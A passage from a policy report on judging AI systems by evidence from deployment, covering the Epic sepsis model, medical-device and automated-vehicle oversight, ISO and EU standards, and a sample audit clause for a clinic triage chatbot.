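The man's haemorrhage fits none of these categories, and SB 53 would require the clinics and the application maker to report incidents only if they had trained a frontier model themselves. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of the reports each year. Readers may learn something about extreme events from these summaries, but not about how well chatbots advise patients.

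### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Rao and colleagues list three public collections of AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria, so an event can appear in one but not another. A workshop attendee complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

The number of news stories about a system depends on three things:

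stories = uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the news.

As with complaints, the count alone doesn't reveal the failure rate. In an invented comparison, the worse chatbot has the better press.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share that reach the news | 12% | 3% |
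| News stories | 12 | 3 |

Chatbot B fails a hundred times as often but gets a quarter of the coverage, perhaps because fewer journalists have heard of the company that makes it. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If stories about Chatbot A double in a year, it may have become more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy. As with complaints, evaluators can still use the collections to decide what kinds of failure to test for.

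Compulsory reports would capture a larger share of serious failures than newspapers do, but neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires providers to report the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. A standard could require providers to state the number of conversations, by version and language, alongside their incident reports. If the clinics' supplier reported two hospital admissions in a month with 50,000 conversations, 1,000 of them urgent, readers could calculate a rate of 1 in 25,000 conversations or 1 in 500 urgent cases. Both rates would be minimums, because patients like the man with the head injury may go to a hospital that never tells the clinics.

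## What medical devices and automated vehicles show

Medicine and road transport already use evidence from deployment to judge AI systems. US hospitals check prediction models on their own patients, and in June 2026 governments agreed on rules that require makers of self-driving cars to report how the cars perform on the road. Both fields have had trouble collecting the evidence and acting on it.

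### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning a patient who developed sepsis would score higher than one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time.

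*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on records from the University of Michigan researchers' own hospital. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. Doctors were already giving antibiotics in time to most of the septic patients it flagged. Only 183 of them were treated late, about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

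In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic and Michigan had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Michigan used a definition closer to the one used by US health authorities and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its measured accuracy could partly reflect cases where a doctor already suspected an infection. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but a buyer who saw only the 0.83 figure could not tell how much it depended on the definition.

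According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside checks of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so Michigan's 0.63 wasn't a universal figure either.

Before the study came out, nurses at the University of Michigan had already reported too many alerts. The university then paused the alerts in April 2020, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. COVID-19 may have made the model less accurate by changing the mix of patients, but even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff.

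Epic released a revised version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. It did better than the original at every site, but its performance varied a great deal between sites.

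| Health system | AUC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that time. The 60% of remaining cases caught at Michigan amount to only 42% of all cases there.

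The study's measure of correct alerts may also be circular, because its definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as septic and the alert as correct. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large distortion unlikely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

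Field evidence had helped to produce a better version, which 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Repeated local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude from cases like this one that a model should be tested at every hospital before it goes into use there, and repeatedly for as long as it stays in use. These tests would replace external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Many people treat one good external validation result as proof that a model works in general.

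A hospital would first run the model on its own historical records. It would then run the model without using the output in patient care, compare the output with what happened to patients, and tune the model with the data from that period. Once the model is live, the hospital would keep checking it and retrain it when performance falls.

The argument is strongest for models whose inputs depend on how a hospital works, such as when staff order a test. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues add that measurement procedures differ between places and that patients and procedures change over time. The sepsis results fit this view. If Michigan had copied Emory's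 alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the test, perhaps far fewer. Repeating the test also matters. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found that a model for predicting deaths among cancer patients had become seven percentage points worse during the pandemic.

Cost is the most common objection. Robert Califf, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Scientific American quotes him alongside Nigam Shah, a co-author of the proposal, who asks whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

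Surveys suggest Califf was too pessimistic about whether hospitals would try to evaluate their AI. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office. Of those, 82% said they had evaluated its accuracy and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after installation, Healthcare Dive reports. But fewer did so for all or most of their models, and a hospital that checks one model out of ten can truthfully answer yes. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites another study that found lower rates, 61% for local accuracy checks and 44% for local bias checks, with much lower rates at rural hospitals and those serving poor areas.

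Small hospitals also have too few patients to validate a prediction model quickly. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the usual advice to include at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 200. In the four-system study, 3.3% of visits involved sepsis. At that rate, a rural hospital with 2,000 visits a year would see about 66 cases a year. It would need about 18 months to reach 100 cases and three years to reach 200, and by then the supplier may have changed the model.

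Successful treatment also makes correct warnings look like false alarms, and *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows the more the model improves outcomes. A hospital could avoid it by withholding the scores for randomly chosen patients, but that becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on them.

These objections are reasons to keep external validation, but hospitals can still add local checks. A rural hospital needs results from elsewhere to decide whether to install a model. It can then use its own few cases to look for gross errors and count alerts. Only large hospitals, or groups of small ones that pool their data, can do everything that Youssef and colleagues propose.

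### A trial with 106,000 women

Validating a device's predictions doesn't show whether patients benefit, and researchers rarely test whether they do. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The search may have missed trials that don't name the product, but the share of devices tested would still be tiny.

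The Swedish mammography trial is one of the best exceptions to this pattern. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women who had either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%.

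Finding more cancers helps women only if earlier treatment improves their outcomes, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, because interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size contains few of them. For example, if 100 women in one group and 88 in the other had an interval cancer, the difference would be 12 and its standard error about 14, so chance alone could easily produce it.

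The detection rate can also rise without any benefit to patients. Suppose that ordinary screening finds 74 cancers and 26 appear later, a detection rate of 74%. If AI finds the same 74 plus 20 slow-growing ones that would never have caused symptoms, the rate rises to 78%, but the same 26 women still get a late diagnosis, and another 20 have treatment they didn't need. The fall in interval cancers in Sweden is some evidence that slow-growing cancers like these don't fully explain the higher detection rate there. Researchers would need longer follow-up to show whether fewer women die.

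The trial also does not show how the software would perform in a country where one radiologist reads each scan, or how its next version would perform. It is good evidence for the arrangement it tested, which saved a lot of work with no sign of more missed cancers. A hospital with a different arrangement would still have to check its own results.

### The FDA's position

The FDA decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, but it has limited means of tracking their performance afterwards. Section 522 of the US law on medical devices lets it order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use. According to Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank, the FDA says that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. The FDA also receives reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The American Hospital Association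 told the FDA in a letter that these categories are too crude for AI. It suggested adding one for shifts between the training data and the patients a device serves, and asked for monitoring duties that depend on risk.

The FDA accepted much of the critics' case in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). It wrote that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments", and asked what hospitals and manufacturers do instead. It also said that it was not proposing a change of policy.

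Changes to a device are a separate problem. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA built its rules for devices that stay the same. The FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year, on condition that the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one on 5,000 recent visits, without raising more alerts. Adding a feature that recommends antibiotics would fall outside the plan. The plan gives the FDA control over planned changes, but it doesn't detect an unplanned decline in performance.

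In August 2026 the FDA went further in a discussion paper on generative AI, which the clinics' chatbot uses. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Before release, a manufacturer would run benchmarks and then confirm the results, for example by testing the system on real patient inputs or running it silently, without using its outputs in care. Later it might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples and watch for falling performance. The law firm Katten (2026) notes that monitoring may also have to cover the foundation model on which a manufacturer's own model is built.

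This exchange would be risky if the monitoring never happened. Lenz, who advises device makers, says the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether new powers are needed and says it is not even draft guidance. The FDA paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

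The FDA has meanwhile begun to pay for some measurement itself. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, under a new contract, the non-profit ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. Hospitals that volunteer are probably better than average at monitoring, so the dashboards may make AI devices look safer than they are at other hospitals.

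### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves. The rules combine several kinds of evidence because each has a different weakness. The example of a child running out from between parked cars shows what each kind can contribute.

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn | What remains unknown |
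|---|---|---|
| Audit of the maker's safety management | Who investigates a near miss, and who can stop the fleet | Whether the car brakes in time |
| Simulation | How the system responds at thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light | Whether the simulator is realistic |
| Track test | Whether a real car stops for a dummy | Situations that nobody staged |
| Road test | How the car behaves around ordinary drivers and pedestrians | Rare events |
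| In-service reporting | Which rare events occur across the whole fleet | How to prevent the first one |

Each part of the evaluation can also expose errors in the others. If the simulated car stops half a metre before the dummy but the real car hits the dummy, the maker can't use the other simulated runs until it has corrected the simulator. The rules therefore set credibility criteria for test environments, and they also require each vehicle to carry a recorder for safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

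The maker assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single pass mark. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a safety case proves that. This makes a safety case harder to check than a braking distance, and its value depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence.

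The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles in countries that apply it. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. Canada, for instance, is expected to update its standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). When the rules were adopted, UN News reported that they would enter into force in about a month. Guidance on applying them was still in draft over the summer.

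Nobody yet knows whether cars approved under the new UN regulations on automated driving will crash less often than cars approved in other ways. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Crash reports in the United States

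The United States has collected field evidence for longer. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, says the order is the only mandatory source of such data now operating. In draft comments, it supported extending the order for three years.

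NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may indicate a defect, such as several cars of one model hitting parked fire engines. The reports are less useful for comparing companies, because the order covers crashes but not the miles driven without one. AI incident reports also lack a denominator.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they learn about. Suppose two fleets each have 100 reportable crashes. One company's cars transmit data after every impact, and it learns of 98. The other relies on reports from owners and the police, and learns of 40. The second fleet looks much safer in the reported data, so its maker has little reason to install better sensors.

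An amendment that took effect in June 2025 significantly eased some of the reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, so any fall in the number of reports after that date may reflect the new rules rather than safer vehicles. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the reporting programme but objected that the amendment dropped the requirement for some reports and did little about underreporting.

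### How much carries over to other AI

Field evidence in these two areas depends on four conditions, and general-purpose models meet them poorly.

| Condition | Medical AI device | Automated vehicle | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined product | Yes, although each hospital may tune its own version | Yes, with stated conditions of use | No, because the same model writes code and gives medical advice |
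| Harm that people can count | Partly, since doctors disagree about who has sepsis | Mostly, because crashes leave damage and injuries | Seldom, since much bad advice leaves no record |
| A regulator with powers | Yes, but with few resources for monitoring | Yes, including recalls | Only for some uses, in some countries |
| Someone who pays | The maker before release, often the hospital afterwards | Mostly the maker | Unsettled |

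A deployer can meet the first condition by narrowing the use. The clinics can count how often their chatbot misses an urgent case, even though nobody can say how often a general-purpose model "fails". Methods from medicine, including silent running, local thresholds and randomised trials, carry over well to an application like this. They don't work well for evaluating the model itself, because a low miss rate at the clinics is almost no evidence of how well the same model drafts letters for a council.

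Harm is harder to count in some other uses of AI. A crash is usually obvious to everyone at the scene, but a tenant who gets wrong advice about rent support may never find out it was wrong. For uses like this, someone has to check a sample of cases for errors, which costs more than waiting for reports.

The sepsis case also shows the effect of a weak third condition. Michigan's researchers found the problem because they chose to look, and each hospital then decided for itself whether to change models. Drivers of defective cars are better protected because a regulator can order a recall. If no regulator has similar powers over AI systems, a bad system could stay in use even after required measurements document its failure rate.

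A car maker can spread the cost of testing over every car it sells, but the clinics can't. Twenty similar networks might each pay for nearly the same evaluation, so sharing one good external evaluation and adding small local checks would be cheaper, as it would be for rural hospitals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studied standards in several industries, recommends matching the rigour of testing and re-approval to the level of risk, which would also avoid most of the expense for low-risk uses.

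A car maker normally decides when its driving software changes. But even for a narrow application with a willing payer, the chatbot's maker rents a model from another company, which can replace that model overnight.

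## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

A standard for the clinics' chatbot has to remain usable when the model changes, and an auditor has to be able to apply it without guessing what the drafters meant. If the standard says "The clinics shall regularly monitor the chatbot and take appropriate action," a network that read ten transcripts in January and decided to do nothing could claim to comply.

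CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), known as EN 18286, is a European standard for companies that provide AI systems. The draft that CEN circulated in October 2025 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory". The usual ISO definition also covers expectations that are "generally implied", but CEN removed those words, so under the draft's definition an auditor can't fail a provider over something that every expert expects but nobody wrote down. CEN also defined monitoring as "repeatedly" determining a system's status, so checking a chatbot every five years might count as monitoring, though checking it once would not.

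### Four forms of requirement

Suppose the drafter wants the clinics to find out how often the chatbot misses an urgent case and to act on what they find. The requirement could take any of four forms.

| Form | Example | What an auditor would inspect | How a firm could comply without improving anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a process | "The clinics shall have a documented procedure for monitoring advice." | The procedure, the minutes and the names of those responsible | Hold a monthly meeting at which nobody discusses a transcript |
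| Use a stated method | "Two doctors shall read 200 random urgent cases a month." | The random draw and the doctors' verdicts | Read the cases, record a miss rate of 15% and file the result |
| Meet a threshold | "The miss rate shall not exceed 7%." | The calculation and the data behind it | Choose a narrower definition of "urgent" |
| Publish results in a stated format | "The clinics shall publish the miss rate each quarter, using the form in Annex B." | Whether the published figures match the records | Publish a bad figure that no patient reads |

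A process requirement is the cheapest to audit, because someone with no medical training can check the paperwork in a day. It also suits almost any system and doesn't go out of date when the model changes. But it lets the clinics decide how thoroughly to look for problems.

If a standard states the method, networks can compare their figures with each other's. But everyone has to keep using that method until the committee revises the text, even if a better one appears.

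A threshold is the only one of the four that rules out a bad chatbot. It isn't enough by itself, because the same chatbot's miss rate ranged from 2.5% to 7.5% depending on whose opinion determined which cases were urgent. Someone also has to justify the number, and for the clinics, the rate at which nurses miss urgent cases on the old web form would be a sensible starting point.

Publishing performance figures is useful when drafters can't agree on a limit, because buyers can then apply their own. The reporting form has to specify the denominator for each rate, or suppliers will choose the one that makes their results look best. Publication does little for patients who have only one clinic nearby.

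A standard for a chatbot's medical advice needs a method, a threshold and a duty to act on the result. A process requirement is probably enough for the chatbot's answers about parking.

### Requirements and advice in the ISO documents

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is the best known of the ISO/IEC documents that deal with monitoring AI. Like ISO's other management standards, it requires an organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. It also requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society. An auditor can check that the organisation made these decisions, but the organisation chooses the measures and decides what results are acceptable.

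ISO/IEC 42003, which is still being written, will give guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks and has an interest in their wider use, is helping to write it. It wants benchmarking to run throughout a system's life, including "ongoing assurance in production". Repeating a benchmark every month would reveal a change in the chatbot's model, but it would still be a laboratory test without real patients, who may leave out symptoms. Because 42003 is guidance, an auditor could use it to interpret 42001 but couldn't fail the clinics for ignoring it.

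Deployment context gets the most attention in ISO/IEC's technical report TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*. ISO's members voted on the final draft between December 2025 and February 2026. In it, SC 42 acknowledges that the history of software quality standards "systematically under-emphasises the role of context of use". It also finds that existing measures mostly concern whether outputs are correct and appear to neglect reliability, usability and security.

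One of its examples is a vision system that recognises objects on the road. The usual score averages precision over all classes of object, so the system could score well by recognising street signs while missing pedestrians. Another example is a hospital's diagnostic model, which is commonly evaluated as if clinicians could act on every prediction. If they have time for only 20 patients a day, the hospital should measure how many of the 20 patients the model ranked highest were ill.

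SC 42 proposes matching the amount and kind of benchmarking to the harm a system could do. A system that chooses advertisements using a simple income estimate would need little benchmarking, while a large neural network that decides on home loans would need much more. The report describes a German scheme with five classes of risk, in which the lowest class calls for correctness checks and the fourth for continuous monitoring, independent audits and regular reports to authorities. SC 42 also warns that a single scale of risk is too crude for systems whose risks vary in several ways, and that people tend to underestimate unlikely events.

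All this is advice, because a technical report contains no requirements. In an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2024), SC 42 called it "necessary" to treat AI systems from a sociotechnical perspective, but the final draft calls this only "helpful". The change may be only editorial, since a technical report shouldn't sound like a requirement, but a drafter can't cite the report as proof that ISO demands field evidence.

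SC 42 is also writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. According to MLCommons, part 2 covers testing techniques over a system's life, and part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). Both had reached the publication stage when MLCommons wrote about them. Part 8, still in progress, covers red teaming of generative AI and what makes a good benchmark.

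Three other projects may help more with evidence from use. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal, lists drafts on logging (ISO/IEC 24970), the data an incident report should contain (25870) and how to design certification schemes for AI systems (42007). With the first two, the clinics and their suppliers might no longer have to invent their own shared record.

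### European harmonised standards

In the European Union, a standard can have legal effects that no ISO document has by itself. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for part of a law. It told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that part of the law, which is called the presumption of conformity. This shifts the burden of proof, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the chatbot's maker followed an accuracy standard cited in the Journal, an authority that thought the chatbot too inaccurate would have to show that it broke the law.

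The presumption makes the wording of a threshold politically important, because a maximum error rate set by a private standards committee would work almost like a legal requirement once the standard is cited. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, including in working-group discussions about fundamental rights. The Commission says its representatives attend meetings as observers and advisers and don't draft the standards.

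The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The request on quality management explicitly includes monitoring after release. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't meet this request because its goals and definitions don't match the quality system that the Act requires, so CEN and CENELEC developed EN 18286.

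| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, including monitoring | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026; cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Still in development in July 2026 |
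| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still in development in July 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert. Those for the two drafts out for comment come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI.

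The only finished standard in the table is a management standard, and those on accuracy are among the least advanced. EN 18286 applies to every sector, so it is unlikely to set a maximum miss rate for patient advice. In the 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with the rules. CEN notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also covers customers' expectations. The draft has clauses on changes to a system, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities. It mentions testing in real-world conditions only in a note about what checks on risks to fundamental rights "can include", so an auditor couldn't insist on it.

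It is also unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives on monitoring. In its revised request, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include accuracy and human oversight. However, the duty to monitor after release is in Article 72.

The timetable for the standards has slipped repeatedly. The first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to slides from the Council of the EU. A second request moved it to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply, so companies would have had no time to use the standards before they needed them. According to the amending law that postponed those rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the late standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

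In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to save time by letting an AI standard skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, drafters leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so auditors may have to apply wording that reviewers have already criticised. Most of the standards in the table are unfinished, and the rules for stand-alone systems start in December 2027, so the remaining drafts have about a year to get through consultation, publication and the Commission's review.

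### Certifying a system that changes

A chatbot's maker may replace its model three times a year, so a certificate issued after one audit would soon describe a model that is no longer in use. A kettle's certificate stays useful because the factory keeps making the same kettle.

Certifiers of management systems handle change by auditing repeatedly. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for these certifiers, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full audit before renewal. This schedule is reasonable for a company's procedures, which change slowly. But a model that changes every four months would go through nine versions in those three years, and the initial audit and two surveillance audits would coincide with only three of them.

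A certificate that gives a buyer more information about performance goes out of date sooner, so a standard for the chatbot has to specify which changes invalidate which evidence.

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | What the clinics do next |
|---|---|---|
| A faster server | Response times | Measure the response times again |
| Nurses answer for 8 hours a day instead of 12 | The share of patients who reach a clinician in time | Measure that share again; tests of the advice still count |
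| New instructions, or a new limit on messages sent to the model | The volunteers' test and the miss rate | Repeat the volunteers' test, then restart at two supervised sites |
| A new model | The same | The same |
| Advice about babies, if the chatbot previously covered only adults and older children | Everything, for that group | Apply for a new certificate for that use |

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Because planned changes are exempt, a provider might list "updates to the underlying model" in its plan, and then no new model would ever count as a substantial modification. A drafter could close this loophole by borrowing from the FDA's change plans and accepting a planned change only if the plan names the test that the new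 version must pass.

The clinics also need to know when the chatbot has changed. Their contract should require notice, and a simple automated check can back this up. Every night, software sends the chatbot the same 100 written cases and counts how often it recommends each course of action. If the chatbot recommended the nurse in 40 cases every night for two months but in 28 last night, the clinics should call the supplier.

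ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or if the client won't allow the audits. The chatbot's certificate should also be suspended if the clinics find too many misses and don't respond, if they skip the tests after a change, or if a month's records are missing. Too many misses in a month shouldn't be enough on their own, because the doctors who record them work for the clinics and would then have a reason to record fewer. But a poor result over a whole year should lead to suspension, because by then the chatbot itself is inadequate.

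The EU's AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so there may be no outside auditor. A chatbot that counts as a medical device may still need an independent assessment. Clinics that want an outsider to check the records should ask for this in the contract.

### A sample clause

The following clause uses the clinics' figures from earlier sections. It is written for the deployer, which holds the transcripts.

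> **Advice in urgent cases**
>
> **Sample.** The deployer shall draw conversations at random from those that the automated screen flagged, until doctors have found 200 urgent cases. It shall also draw 470 conversations at random from those that the screen did not flag. Two doctors shall judge each conversation separately, using the list of urgent symptoms in Annex A, and a third shall settle disagreements.
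>
> **Frequency.** The deployer shall repeat this review every calendar month and finish it by the tenth day of the following month.
>
> **Threshold.** The chatbot shall miss fewer than 20 of the 200 urgent cases.
>
> **Response.** If the chatbot misses 15 to 19 cases, doctors shall read another 200 urgent cases within seven days. If it misses 20 or more, the deployer shall, within 24 hours, stop it from recommending self-care. The deployer shall report any missed emergency to the medical director on the day a doctor finds it.
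>
> **Records.** The deployer shall keep the random draw, each doctor's verdict, the versions in service, and the date and author of each decision for three years.

An auditor could check compliance without deciding what is "appropriate". The auditor would pick a month, rerun the random draw, recount the misses and compare the dates. If there were 22 misses in March, the auditor would ask for the system log that shows when self-care advice stopped.

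A simple count is less sensitive than the betting method described earlier, especially to a small rise that lasts for months. It is used here because a clinic manager can check it by hand.

### Looking for loopholes

The clause sets no limit on false alarms, so a chatbot that sent everyone to a nurse would pass. A limit of 15% of non-urgent cases would not give the doctors more to read, because they already read more than 900 non-urgent conversations a month.

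The monthly threshold is also too lenient on a chatbot that is consistently mediocre. One with a true miss rate of 8% would reach 20 misses in fewer than one month in five. A yearly limit of 7%, or 168 misses in 2,400 urgent cases, would catch that chatbot about 96% of the time and would almost never flag one with a true rate of 5%.

If the supplier adjusted the automated screen to flag only obvious emergencies, the 200 cases would become easier and the miss rate would fall. The 470 unflagged conversations give some protection against this. They should contain about one urgent case if the screen catches 90% of urgent cases, but about five if it catches only half. A rule that invalidates the month's result if they contain four or more urgent cases would detect the weaker screen about 73% of the time, with a 2% risk of a false alarm.

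Tired or loyal doctors could overlook misses. Suppose they record 10 misses in a month that had 20. The auditor's own doctor could reread a random 50 of the 190 cases marked as good. This would take less than two hours and have about a 96% chance of finding at least one hidden miss. One disputed case proves little, but it is a good reason to reread the rest.

The clause doesn't yet require anyone to find the cause of a problem. After 20 misses, the clinics could switch off self-care advice and restore it unchanged two days later. They should have to identify the cause and pass the volunteers' test before restoring it. A supplier might also release a new version after a bad month and argue that the old result no longer applies, so misses should count towards the monthly and yearly totals whichever version made them.

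Monthly sampling can detect faults late, however well the requirement is drafted. If a fault doubles the miss rate on 1 March, the clinics may not know until 10 April, and by then about 67 additional patients will have had bad advice. Monthly sampling therefore has to be used alongside the tests after each change and the nightly check, which can catch some faults within a day.

### The burden on a small clinic

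Across the whole network, the clause requires two doctors to read each of about 670 flagged conversations and 470 others every month. At two minutes per reading, that takes 76 hours of doctors' time, or less than six seconds per conversation when averaged over 50,000 conversations.

An independent clinic with 2,500 conversations a month has only about 50 urgent cases, of which the screen flags 45. It can't comply with the clause as written. If it read all 150 flagged conversations and 470 others, the work would take 41 hours, almost eleven times as much per conversation as in the network. If the alarm were set at 5 misses in 45 cases, the clinic would still detect a doubled miss rate in fewer than half of months, and it would get a false alarm in about 7% of months.

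Small clinics should not be exempt, because a missed heart attack is just as dangerous there. The clause could instead let clinics that use the same version of the chatbot pool their samples. If twenty small clinics did so, each would contribute about four hours of doctors' time a month. The supplier could organise the pool, but someone else should draw the sample.

A pooled average can hide a clinic where the chatbot does badly, perhaps because many of its patients write in Spanish or because no nurse answers after 5 pm. So each clinic should still report missed emergencies, test its own nurse button every week, and each month phone ten patients the chatbot told to stay at home. If each call takes ten minutes, the calls add less than two hours of work a month. A clinic that can't do these checks should use the chatbot only to book appointments and leave medical advice to the nurses.

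## Whether standards bodies should take this on

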